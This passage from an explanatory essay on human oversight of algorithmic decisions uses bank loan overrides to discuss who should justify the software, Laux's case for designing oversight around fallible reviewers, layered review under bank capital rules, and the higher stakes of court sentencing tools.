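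Green would have the agency justify the algorithm before using it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. Under comply or explain, whoever sets the default should therefore give the first explanation. Before asking the loan officer why she overrode a recommendation to refuse a loan, the bank should have to show that its software predicts loan defaults better than its officers do, and explain why the cut-off is 10%. It should also state in advance what results would make it withdraw the software.

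### Planning for overseers who fail

The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts much of the same evidence but puts more effort into repairing human oversight. His *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that we should expect overseers to be incompetent or badly motivated some of the time, and design institutions to limit the damage. Democracies already treat officials this way, with courts, fixed terms and duties to give reasons.

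Laux distinguishes people who help make a decision from people who correct it afterwards. The loan officer belongs to the first group and the credit manager to the second. The officer may agree too readily with the AI's recommendation, while the manager may ignore a problem because fixing it would reduce lending. A duty to give reasons that falls only on the officer provides no check on the manager.

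The bank capital rules require several layers of review. Officers propose overrides, independent staff approve them and managers review the results. Internal auditors must examine the credit approval process every year, and a supervisor can inspect all of it. This is close to what Laux recommends, although the rules exist more to protect banks from losses than to protect applicants from unfair refusals.

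Extra layers of review don't guarantee attention. About a third of the banks in the ECB's review didn't monitor overrides properly, even though they had auditors and validation teams. Each layer also costs money, so a bank making £12,000 loans may reasonably settle for one independent reader and an annual analysis of results. A court that uses software to help decide who goes to jail should do considerably more, because it can't observe most of its mistakes and the people who suffer from them can't go to another court.
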